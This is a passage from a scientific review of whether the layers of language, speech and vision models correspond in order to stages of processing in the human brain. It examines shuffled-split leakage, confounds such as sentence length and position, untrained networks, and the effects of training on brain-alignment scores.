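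But fMRI's slowness does not explain why Yang and colleagues found no order across areas. fMRI is slow everywhere, yet it shows a progression through the visual cortex and a difference between primary and surrounding auditory areas. If language models' alignment with the brain had a spatial order of similar strength, fMRI should detect it. The averaging within regions and the low scores are more plausible reasons for missing it. Electrodes resolve timing well, but Goldstein and colleagues' conclusions about the temporal pole rest on only six of them.

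The amount of context may matter most for the deeper layers. Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL up to 1,023 preceding words, while Yang and colleagues gave BERT a single sentence. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) scanned seven Japanese speakers with fMRI during conversations and gave language models between 1 and 32 seconds of the preceding dialogue. Longer context improved the predictions, which were generally best in the middle layers. But the pattern was still not a simple hierarchy, because while people were listening, the fit to primary auditory cortex rose again near the models' output layers, where an ordered correspondence would predict the weakest fit.

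Nakagi and colleagues also found that, when the models had at least four seconds of context, how well a layer fit brain activity closely followed its intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions its representations vary along. Yang and colleagues found no such relationship. In their data, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10, while brain scores were highest in the middle layers. The amount of context may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models, languages and tasks.

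Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) show in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* why context could change which layer appears to fit best. One participant read for about 51 hours, one word at a time, while 19 scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. For each of 33 levels of a Llama model (the input vectors and 32 layers), they trained a decoder to identify the word from half a second of EEG. The score was how often the correct word was among the decoder's top ten choices, in percentage points above chance. When the alternatives came from the same passage, so that only the word itself could help, the score was 10.1 at the input, peaked at 11.8 after one layer and fell to 7.6 at the last.

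They then replaced each word's prediction with the prediction for another word in the same passage, so that only information about the passage could raise the score. This score rose with model depth, from 1.0 to 7.2 points. The EEG from a single word contained information about both the word and its surroundings, and these matched different depths of the model. The results come from one reader and do not show the order in which brain areas process language. But they imply that a study can favor shallow or deep layers depending on whether its scores mainly reflect individual words or the passage.

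BERT received only one sentence of context, so its deep layers contained little information about the passage that could help predict activity, even in brain areas that track a story over minutes. Repeating Yang and colleagues' comparison with several minutes of context would test whether deeper layers then match those areas better. The test would need safeguards, because longer context also makes a model's vectors change slowly, and these can match slow changes in a brain recording by chance.

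## Which testing errors and simple features can produce high brain scores?

A model can get a high brain score without any interesting similarity to the brain. For example, slow changes in the model may match slow changes in the recording by chance, or the test data may be too much like the training data. Researchers may also credit a deep layer with a prediction that comes from something as simple as sentence length. Correcting these problems can change which layer scores best, so they directly affect claims about hierarchy.

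### Shuffled test data

The best-documented case began with Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), who used 43 models to predict three sets of recordings from people reading or listening to language. GPT-2 XL scored highest on the largest set, explaining all of the explainable variance in it. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2 XL, works to predict the next word.

Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings, concentrating on an fMRI dataset in which people read short passages one sentence at a time, with one brain scan per sentence. In the first experiment, nine participants read 96 passages of four sentences. In the second, six participants read 72 passages of three or four sentences.

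Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, assigning individual sentences to the training or test data at random. The test data could therefore include the second sentence of a passage whose first and third sentences were in the training data. Much of the brain's activity is unrelated to the task, and some of it can last as long as a person spends on a passage, so scans of neighboring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. This is an example of temporal autocorrelation. A regression can exploit it by predicting that the second sentence's scan will look like the scans on either side. To do this, it needs only features that are similar within a passage and different between passages.

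Feghhi and colleagues built a model with only this property, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). They gave each sentence its own column in a table, with a 1 in that column and 0 in all the others. They then blurred the 1s along each passage with a bell-shaped filter, so that neighboring sentences had overlapping values and sentences from different passages had no overlap. The features contain no words, grammar or meaning.

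Here is an invented version with two passages, A and B, of three sentences each.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose a voxel's average response is 0, but its signal happens to be high throughout passage A, with a response of 2 to both A1 and A3. If A2 is the test sentence, the smallest weights that fit A1 and A3 are about 1.1 for each of the first three features. The prediction for A2 is then 1.1 × (0.6 + 1 + 0.6), or about 2.4, which is close to the true response. If all of passage A is in the test data instead, the first three features are 0 in every training row, so their weights stay at 0 and the model can only predict the average response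 of 0.

Holding out whole passages is called a contiguous split, and OASM scores zero on it by construction. On shuffled splits, OASM predicted the brain data better than GPT-2 XL did in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Adding GPT-2 XL to OASM increased the explained variance by only 15.3% and 37.7%, respectively, relative to OASM alone.

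The other two datasets had the same problem to different degrees. In one, five patients with electrodes on the cortex read 52 eight-word sentences, and OASM accounted for 56.8% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. In the other, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI. OASM's R² was about 104 times GPT-2 XL's with shuffled splits, and GPT-2 XL did no better than chance with contiguous splits.

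Sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in topic, so OASM may partly stand in for meaning, and these figures don't mean that 81.5% of GPT-2 XL's score had nothing to do with language. A shuffled split cannot separate meaning from whatever else OASM captures, so a high score on such a split is weak evidence for either.

### The reversed layer profile

Feghhi and colleagues also found that the type of split changed which GPT-2 XL layers predicted the brain data best. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers did best and the intermediate layers did worst, but with contiguous splits the intermediate layers did best. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second, so layers that scored well with shuffled splits tended to score poorly with contiguous ones.

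The reversal in layer preference shows that the leak raises some layers' scores much more than others', presumably because those layers represent sentences from the same passage more similarly. This uneven inflation could even create a false hierarchy. Association areas integrate information over longer periods than sensory areas do, so their recordings may be more autocorrelated. If deeper layers also change more slowly, shuffled splits could match them to association areas because both are slow.

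The same laboratory extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* after a 2025 preprint titled "Illusions of alignment". The researchers tested 45 models and represented each sentence or scan by its last word's vector, the average of its word vectors or their sum. For the passages, the correlation between the shuffled and contiguous layer profiles was −0.60 with the last word, −0.86 with the average and −0.85 with the sum. For the stories, the correlations were 0.46, −0.65 and −0.44, in the same order. For the electrode data, all three were between 0.52 and 0.61, probably because electrical recordings are less autocorrelated than fMRI.

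Few of the studies that report a hierarchy in language have this flaw. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used shuffled splits, seven of them on these three datasets. Among 28 language studies that used other recordings, only one shuffled its data. That study, by Mischler and colleagues, reported a spatial order in language. Its recordings came from electrodes, so the effect of shuffling may be small, but the result needs repeating with contiguous splits.

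### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Contiguous splits remove the leak, but a layer can still score well for uninteresting reasons. Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes a model more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the number of words in each sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, from first to fourth.

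An untrained GPT-2 XL represents sentence length and position by accident. A nonlinear function in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a small positive average. When researchers add up a sentence's word vectors, these positive amounts accumulate, so longer sentences have larger totals. The network also adds a fixed vector to each token according to its position in the text. These vectors are random before training but the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position have similar totals. Length and position together accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained network explained in the first experiment and all of it in the second.

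Feghhi and colleagues applied a form of variance partitioning to the trained GPT-2 XL. They added features one set at a time, from simple to complex, and measured how much of the model's explained variance the features also explained.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
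| Adding a vector for the sense of each word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Feghhi and colleagues took the fixed word vectors from a transformer, averaging its vectors for each word across senses, and used a version of the text in which they had replaced each pronoun with the noun it referred to. To check that neither choice mattered, they repeated the analysis with GloVe vectors and the original pronouns. Length, position and GloVe accounted for 85.4% and 90.1%.

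The results in the table leave little for context to explain, and context is the main thing that deeper layers of a language model add. These passages are therefore a weak test of whether the brain builds up meaning in the same stages as a language model. However, the percentages do not show that the brain responds to sentence length itself, because variance shared by two feature sets could come from either. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. But neural activity in that dataset rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected it attribute the rise to the building of sentence meaning. Position could therefore be a trivial cue or a stand-in for comprehension.

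Hadidi and colleagues found similar results with contiguous splits and other language models. In every dataset, position and word rate, together with GloVe for the passages, accounted for more than 80% of the variance in brain responses that GPT-2 XL explained. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the regions in the story data.

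They also describe a positional effect that contiguous splits cannot remove. Antonello and colleagues noticed in 2023 that fMRI signals change in a characteristic way over the first 100 seconds of a story. A model that represents position can learn this pattern from the training stories and predict it in the test story. Antonello and colleagues therefore left the start of each story out of the test data.

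### How far the criticism extends

In a signed review of the preprint, posted in *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed that language researchers should almost never use shuffled splits, but worried that readers would dismiss a whole field because of errors in a few papers. Nastase checked a selection of other studies and found that most used contiguous splits. Those included the studies by Caucheteux and King and by Kumar and colleagues that bear on the order of layers in language, and all of Nastase's own work with Uri Hasson's laboratory, where Goldstein and colleagues did their study of layer timing.

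Nastase's other objections concern the data. The three datasets have between 5 and 10 participants each, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little chance to benefit from context. All three analyses covered only areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. Such areas might be active throughout every sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to explain and favor simple features like position. Some of the disputed findings hold up in larger datasets. Caucheteux and King, for example, used fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and found that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better.

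Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published paper. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and note that studies with longer stories and more participants often find the relationship. Two other studies suggest that position and length do not fully explain brain scores. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* finds that the words that matter most for brain scores in two story datasets mostly carry meaning and information about the wider discourse. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match with fMRI remains when the researchers reduce the number of features, so model size alone does not explain it.

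The leak also affects larger datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for building encoding models, compares splits on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories, including the *Little Prince* dataset. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones. Removing the data next to the boundary between training and test sets lowered the scores further, because the end of one block resembles the start of the next.

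Repeated sentences and recording length can also leak information about the test data. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of systems that reconstruct language from brain activity, describes an audit of studies that tested these systems on new participants. The new participants had read or heard the same sentences as the training participants, so the systems could have memorized the sentences. In another audit, random noise with no brain signal helped a system predict words because the length of each recording indicated the length of the sentence.

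Nastase proposes several tests stricter than a contiguous split: new stories, words absent from the training data, language-model context that restarts at the boundary between training and test data, and new participants. These tests aren't specific to layers, but a preferred layer that changed from one test to the next would be poor evidence for a hierarchy.

### Neighboring words and apparent prediction

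The timing of a layer's fit can also mislead, because words in natural speech depend on the words around them. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, which analyzed the podcast recordings that Goldstein and colleagues later used to study layer timing, reports that GloVe vectors predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word began. This early fit was stronger for words that were easier to predict. Both findings seemed to support the idea that listeners activate a representation of a word before they hear it.

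Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that correlations within the speech could explain both why a word's features correlate with brain activity before the word begins and why this effect is larger for predictable words. Suppose that the brain responds only to the word it is hearing, and that one feature of this word has a correlation of 0.5 with the recording. If the same feature of the next word has a correlation of 0.4 with that of the current word, and no other connection to the recording, the next word's feature will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with activity before that word begins, even though the brain has predicted nothing. Predictable words tend to be more closely related to the words before them, so this correlation would be larger for them.

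Schönmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech. Word vectors predicted the sound before word onset in a similar pattern, even though sound cannot make predictions. Earlier researchers had tried to correct for the dependencies between words by removing the part of each word's vector that the previous word could account for, but the effects persisted.

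Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. They used the podcast recordings and MEG from people who each listened to about 10 hours of stories. Removing the influence of the eight preceding words from each word's vector left the fit before word onset largely intact. They did not take this as evidence of prediction, because the regression fitted before word onset might capture a different relationship from the one fitted after it.

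To test whether the brain activates the coming word in advance, they fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after word onset, where the fit was strongest, and used it to predict activity at other times. If the brain did so, the regression should also have worked well before onset. It worked only for a short period just before the word, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the period in question. Even this success disappeared once they removed the correlation between activity before and after onset, although the ordinary fit before onset remained. Adding the next word's vector to the model helped only after listeners had heard that word, whereas adding the previous word's vector helped well into the current one.

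The two studies disagree about how much a statistical correction can remove. Schönmann and colleagues argue that an effect that survives the correction can still come from the speech, since the effect also survives in the sound itself. Azizpour and colleagues' stricter test does not depend on who is right, because it checks whether activity before and after word onset has the same form.

This matters for the order in which Goldstein and colleagues found that the layers' fits peaked. They took each word's vectors from the position of the previous word, and the layers may differ in how closely their vectors relate to the surrounding words, so the lag at which a layer fits best could depend partly on the text. Researchers could test this by using the same layers to predict the podcast's sound at every lag. If the layers peaked in the same order, the order in the brain data would not be good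 evidence of shared stages.

### Familiar features in speech models

Speech models raise a similar question about acoustics. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, a study that *PLOS Computational Biology* published in October 2026, also used the podcast recordings. They asked how much of the fit of three speech models (Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM) they could reproduce with six sets of familiar features:

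- the strength of each sound frequency over time;
- how these frequencies change over time and across the frequency range;
- whether anyone is speaking;
- the speech sounds in each word;
- each word's grammatical role;
- each word's meaning, in the form of GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions.

Together, these features accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the speech models' earliest layers explained, and more than 75% in the latest layers. The part that these features could not explain grew with layer depth and model size, and was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus.

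The hierarchy is still visible when these features are considered. The early layers captured most of the brain-relevant information about sound frequencies, and this share fell with depth, from 0.90 to 0.61 in HuBERT and by less in the other two models. The share for speech sounds rose steeply after the first layers and stayed near 0.95, while the shares for grammar and meaning rose more gradually and peaked later. An ordered correspondence between the models and the brain would predict this sequence. But any system that understands speech would need to go from sound to meaning, so the sequence is weak evidence that the brain and the models use the same intermediate steps.

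Differences in time windows alone may explain part of the order. Whisper's early layers represent very short stretches of sound precisely, and its later layers represent longer stretches less precisely. Shimizu and colleagues measured how much variance the layers shared with features of the preceding half second of sound. In Heschl's gyrus, which responds to short stretches of sound, the shared variance fell with layer depth. In the superior temporal gyrus, which integrates sound over longer periods, it rose until about layer 16.

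Not all six sets are trivial. A theory of speech comprehension has to explain grammar and word meaning, among other things, and GPT-4 supplied the measure of meaning. The result mainly shows that researchers can describe what the early layers contribute without appealing to anything peculiar to neural networks. A claim about shared computation would have to start with the unexplained portion in the later layers.

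### A few dozen directions

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) asked how much of a language model's representation a brain score depends on. They used five trained language models, an untrained GPT-2 and three datasets: the podcast recordings, recordings from electrodes deep in the brains of people watching *Cars 2*, and fMRI of people listening to stories.

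Their method, reduced-rank regression, first fits a ridge regression from a layer to all the recording sites at once. It then finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the regression's predictions, and the directions in the layer that produce them. The researchers then fit a new regression using only those directions. Between 1% and 3% of the layer's dimensions were enough to recover the full score. In the podcast data, the average was 20 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which does not use the brain data, generally needed hundreds.

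Directions that Paris and Finn found in one group of people also worked for a person outside the group and, to a lesser extent, in other datasets, so they are not just noise from one recording. But some of the information in them is plainly not linguistic understanding. They contained more information about speech volume than the same number of principal components did, although the models had received only a transcript. Louder moments tend to coincide with certain words or positions in a sentence, and the regression uses those words as a substitute for loudness. Position in the sentence was also easier to recover from these directions.

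If a few dozen directions determine the score, two layers can differ greatly in most of what they represent and still score the same. This would help explain why Yang and colleagues saw nearly flat scores across layers whose representations clearly differed. Paris and Finn point out that the number of directions may be small because coarse recordings contain only enough signal to support tens of dimensions, or because the models lack part of what the brain represents.

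### The same words in different roles

Most of these studies separate simple features from complex ones statistically, after the recording. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025, revised May 2026) instead uses sentences designed to keep them apart. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a high-field fMRI scanner. The sentences came in six groups, and those in a group shared most of their words. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added or removed words, while others swapped the roles, which changed who did what to whom but kept nearly the same words.

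Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain data with several models. One model averaged fixed word vectors and so ignored word order. A hybrid model kept a separate vector for each role, such as the person acting and the thing acted on. They also tested five transformers and averaged the results. Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, the transformers matched the brain's language areas no better than the word averages did, because most pairs differ in their words, so any model can distinguish them.

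The result was different for the 918 pairs from the same group, where the correlation with the brain data was −0.204 for the word averages, −0.045 for the transformers and 0.070 for the role-based model. A negative correlation means that sentences a model represented as more alike tended to be less alike in the brain. The transformers did better than the word averages but still represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar.

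Transformers do represent who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's ratings for the same-group pairs. The experiment shows only that the overall distances between transformer vectors give this information too little weight. An encoding model could find it and weight it more heavily, which is one reason a transformer could get a good encoding score and still do poorly in this experiment.

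There are also reasons for caution about the brain data. The similarity ratings that people gave these sentence pairs had almost no correlation with the brain data, which is hard to explain if the scans mainly reflected sentence meaning. The correlations are also small, and long sentences had similar brain patterns regardless of their content, although controlling for length did not change the main result.

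Fodor and colleagues' test of Llama 3's layers is the most relevant to hierarchy claims. Across all pairs, layer 2 matched best. After they removed the similarity that the visual cortex also showed, which reflects how the sentences look on a screen, the best match moved to about layer 28. As with the shuffled splits, a control unrelated to language changed which layer matched best.

### Controls for hierarchy claims

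Researchers therefore need to apply each control to every layer and area, not only to the highest-scoring layer. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses one of the fullest sets of controls, including random features with the same autocorrelation as the real ones, time-shifted recordings, scrambled word order and swapped layer labels. Swapping the labels has the same weakness as Goldstein and colleagues' shuffled layer numbers. The table lists these controls with the others discussed above.

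| Trivial explanation | Control | What surviving it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings close in time resemble each other | Hold out whole passages, stories or scanning runs, and drop data next to the boundary | The layer predicts responses to material from a different period |
| Slow features match slow signals by chance | Use random features with the same autocorrelation, and shift the recordings in time | The match depends on this particular stimulus |
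| Training and test data share sentences | Split by stimulus as well as by participant | The layer predicts responses to new sentences |
| The layer encodes length, position or word rate | Add these as a separate feature set, and leave out the start of each story | The layer adds something beyond the layout and pace of the text |
| The layer encodes the meanings of single words | Add fixed word vectors, and test sentences that share words but differ in roles | The layer matches the brain's use of context or sentence structure |
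| The layer encodes familiar speech features | Add sound frequencies, speech sounds, grammar and word meaning | The layer explains activity that these features miss |
| Neighboring words are related | Repeat the analysis on the speech sound, and test whether a regression fitted after word onset works before it | The timing reflects the brain and not only the text |
| Sentences look alike on the screen | Remove the similarity found in visual cortex | The match goes beyond appearance |
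| The preferred layer depends on analysis choices | Choose layers on separate validation data, and combine word vectors in several ways | The layer profile is stable |
| Any smooth change across layers gives an order | Compare the layers with blends of the first and last layers | The intermediate layers contribute to the order |

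## Do untrained or differently trained networks match the brain as well?

To test whether a brain score depends on what a network learned, researchers replace its learned weights with random ones, or train the same architecture on different data, and repeat the comparison with the brain. If the score stays the same, it is poor evidence about learned representations. It may still be evidence about the architecture, because a convolutional network with random weights applies local filters, nonlinear functions and pooling just as a trained one does.

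Comparisons with untrained networks still involve learning, because the encoding model fits its own weights to the brain data. When a layer has thousands of random filters, the model has many features to choose from. Training could also improve the overall score without changing which layer matches which area, for example by raising all layers' scores equally.

### Untrained image networks

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared trained and untrained versions of nine convolutional architectures with 8 to 201 layers. The trained versions had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The untrained versions had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights in each layer. The brain data were fMRI recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

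Storrs and colleagues ran representational similarity analysis twice, once with each layer's features unchanged and once after reweighting the 100 main directions of variation within each layer to fit human IT. Both times, they also fitted weights for combining the layers and tested the result on new people and new pictures. The table shows the average share of explainable variance in IT that the networks accounted for.

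| Networks | Features as they were | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

Training alone added 7 percentage points and reweighting alone added 9, but the two together added 36. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to recognize objects gives a network features that matter in IT, but in different proportions. Reweighting helps a random network less because the network has fewer useful features. Even so, the untrained networks reached almost half the score of the trained ones, so a paper that reports only the trained score would overstate how much learning contributes.

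Results for V1 are mixed. Storrs and colleagues found that training improved the match there too, but Truzzi and Cusack had reported in 2020 that untrained networks could match V1 better than trained ones. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, also found an advantage for the untrained network, using a small network and fMRI from three people who viewed 720 images. The correlation with V1 was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. In LOC, the object-responsive region, the trained network did better, with a correlation of 0.008 compared with −0.003 for the untrained one.

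Leutenegger (2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*) then traced the V1 result to whether researchers subtract each voxel's average response when preparing the data. If they don't, every image's pattern contains the same profile of averages, scaled by how strongly the image drives V1. The dissimilarities between images then mostly reflect differences in this overall strength, which depends on an image's contrast. The untrained network's dissimilarities depended on overall strength even more than the trained network's did, so they matched V1's better. Subtracting the profile reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

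With ridge regression, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in the original data and in all eight participants of a second dataset. But a baseline that measured only brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. A layer's match to V1 is therefore evidence of a shared first stage only if the layer predicts V1 better than this baseline does.

Several studies have found a clearer benefit from training in later visual areas. Farahat (2025) reports that convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well if they are complex enough, but do not predict late visual cortex well. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* similarly found that a trained ResNet-50 was much more accurate than the same network with random weights for areas that respond to faces, bodies and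 places.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) give architecture a larger role. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of very wide networks with random weights, from three families of architecture, to recordings from humans and from monkey V4 and IT. Convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as closely as well-known pretrained models when pooling shrank their feature maps and the number of maps grew with depth.

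The width of these networks may explain part of the disagreement. A regression can predict well from a very large set of random features even if few of them are useful individually. The study by Kazemian and colleagues is therefore good evidence that convolution and pooling suit the visual cortex, but weaker evidence that a random layer represents images as IT does, because the regression selects the parts of the layer that fit.

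*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (Kuhn et al., 2025) describes an automated search for architectures that match the brain well with random weights. The networks it found had clear hierarchies and matched the brain better than pretrained image classifiers. They had not learned from images, but the search used brain responses to choose their designs, so they are not untrained in the usual sense. The result supports a hierarchical design to the extent that the search could have chosen non-hierarchical ones.

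### How architecture can produce an order

A convolutional network has one kind of order before any training. Let r be the width, in pixels, of the image region that can affect a unit, and let j be the distance in pixels between the centers of neighboring units' regions. Both start at 1 in the image itself. A filter or pooling window that is k units wide and moves s units at a time changes them to

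r′ = r + (k − 1) · j and j′ = s · j.

Suppose a network has four convolutional layers with filters three units wide, and a pooling step between layers that is two units wide and moves two units at a time. Units in the four layers respond to regions 3, 8, 18 and 38 pixels wide, compared with 3, 5, 7 and 9 without pooling. These widths don't depend on the weights, so they are the same in a random network as in a trained one.

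Receptive fields also grow from V1 to IT, so deeper layers may predict later areas better simply because both cover more of the image, as St-Yves and colleagues suggested for their brain-trained networks.

Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways*. They compared 81 trained image networks with recordings from neurons in macaques and mice. Twelve of the networks were spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. To compare networks of different sizes, they expressed each preferred layer as a fraction of the network's depth for all networks except the transformers.

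In macaques, the best-matching layer for IT was deeper than the one for V4 on all three similarity measures. The six mouse areas showed no consistent order, in line with the earlier mouse study by Shi and colleagues. The mouse areas' best-matching layers came at a greater relative depth in shallow networks than in deep ones, but always after the network had reduced its feature maps from 28 × 28 positions to 14 × 14. For macaque IT, the best-matching layers were near the end of the network, after further reductions.

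The preferred layer therefore followed the resolution of the map more closely than the fraction of layers the image had passed through. If preferred depth measured how many processing steps an area is from the eye, adding layers without changing the resolution should not move the match in this way. However, networks usually add filters at the same points where they shrink the map, so resolution, receptive-field size and the number of features all change together, and these data cannot separate their effects.

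### Does training add to the order?

Receptive fields grow from layer to layer in the same way before and after training. If that growth alone were enough to produce the ordered match between layers and brain regions, random networks should show the same order as trained ones, but they usually have not. With random weights, the order reversed in Cichy and colleagues' study of images and disappeared in Kell and colleagues' study of sounds, although the 2021 study of speech networks found a hierarchy with an untrained architecture.

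Storrs and colleagues' layer-by-layer results also suggest that training matters. The untrained networks matched IT about equally well at every depth, while the trained networks matched it best between half and three quarters of the way through. Storrs and colleagues argue that a benefit from spatial scale alone should also have appeared in the untrained networks.

But training alone did not separate V1 from IT. Before reweighting, the trained networks matched V1 best at 59% of their depth and IT at 56%, which is nearly the same depth. After reweighting, the peaks moved to 48% for V1 and 70% for IT. The order therefore depended on fitting as well as training. Storrs and colleagues did not report these peaks for untrained networks with reweighted features, so their study does not show whether random features would also have separated the two areas after fitting.

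Image transformers provide a useful test because their design does not force receptive fields to grow with depth. Attention lets each patch of the image draw on every other patch from the first layer. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares fMRI and MEG recordings with DINOv3 transformers, which learned from images without labels. The study separately varied the models' size, the amount of training and the type of training images.

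The match in timing reached half its final value after about 0.7% of training, and the encoding score did so after about 2%. The spatial match, or how well the order of the layers follows the layout of the cortex, took about 4%. Training therefore created much of these models' ordered correspondence with the brain.

During training, the models reached their final match to areas near V1 sooner than to prefrontal areas. The representations they learned last matched areas that expand most during human development and have thick cortex, little myelin (the insulation around nerve fibers) and slow timescales. These properties tend to change together between sensory and association cortex, so the correlations do not show which of them matters. The delay may mean only that the features needed to predict association cortex are harder to learn.

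Training improves both the alignment score and the match between the order of the network's layers and the order of brain areas, at least in most of the vision and hearing studies. This doesn't necessarily mean the network learns the brain's sequence of transformations. A transformer that learned to combine information over larger regions of the input in its deeper layers would also develop such an order, which would still track receptive-field size.

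### Different images, similar scores

Comparing networks trained on different material also tests what learning contributes. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) ran about 1.8 billion regressions on 224 image models. When they held other factors constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well, as did models with different training objectives. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

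Other comparisons also found that the training images matter, but they do not favor any single property of an image set. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, two architectures predicted neurons best when trained on ImageNet, a set of about a million labeled photographs. Versions trained on 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion Instagram images did worse, so more data did not guarantee a better match. The study of category-selective areas found that models trained on broad image sets did better than models trained only on faces, even though one of the areas responds mainly to faces. Among the DINOv3 models, those trained on pictures of everyday human surroundings matched the brain better than those trained on the same number of satellite or microscope images.

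Conwell and colleagues also found that many models scored about equally well although their representations clearly differed. They suspect that the usual methods for linking models to brains are too flexible. Similar scores across architectures could therefore mean either that different networks learn the same brain-like features or that a regression can extract enough useful features from almost any competent network.

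### Language models trained on proteins

Iñigo Parra's *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* compares language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences, which are strings of amino acids. The protein models learned to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does on text, so this control changes the training data but keeps the objective. The comparison used fMRI from six people who read 243 sentences. The brain score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by a noise ceiling of 0.32.

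The protein models scored 0.03 or less. The weakest text-trained model with the same objective, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.23. So learning to fill in missing tokens is not enough to make a transformer match the brain's language areas. This comparison is stronger evidence than one with an untrained network, because the protein models had learned a great deal about the structure of sequences.

The protein-model control leaves open which part of language training matters. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of single letters for amino acids, so it cannot take in English words as single units. The control removes most of the information about which words a sentence contains, as well as grammar and meaning. Fixed word vectors account for much of what language models predict in such data, so the loss of word identity could explain most of the gap. A model that had learned English words but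 no sentence structure would be a more informative control.

Parra's sentences come from the passages that Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed, but Parra does not say whether the five cross-validation folds kept each passage together, which adds some doubt to the comparison. If passages were split across folds, the text-trained models could have had an advantage because they represent sentences on the same topic as similar, which a protein model cannot do.

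### Alignment during training

Language training raises the brain score only early on. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of brain recordings with 34 public training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Up to about 128 million tokens, the models matched the brain no better than they had before training. The match then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and stayed flat. Models of very different sizes followed almost the same course.

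The models kept improving after that point on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, but their match to the brain followed their performance on grammar tests more closely. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language areas mainly represent the structure of language, while other regions handle broader knowledge. The alignment score may instead depend on simple information about words that any language model learns early, as the analyses of word vectors suggest.

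Either way, a network can get a high score without most of what a large language model learns. These results concern the overall match, so they do not show whether or when an order among the layers appears. To find out, researchers would have to identify the layer that best matches each brain area at every training checkpoint, while controlling for autocorrelation and word features.

### Language models trained mainly on another language

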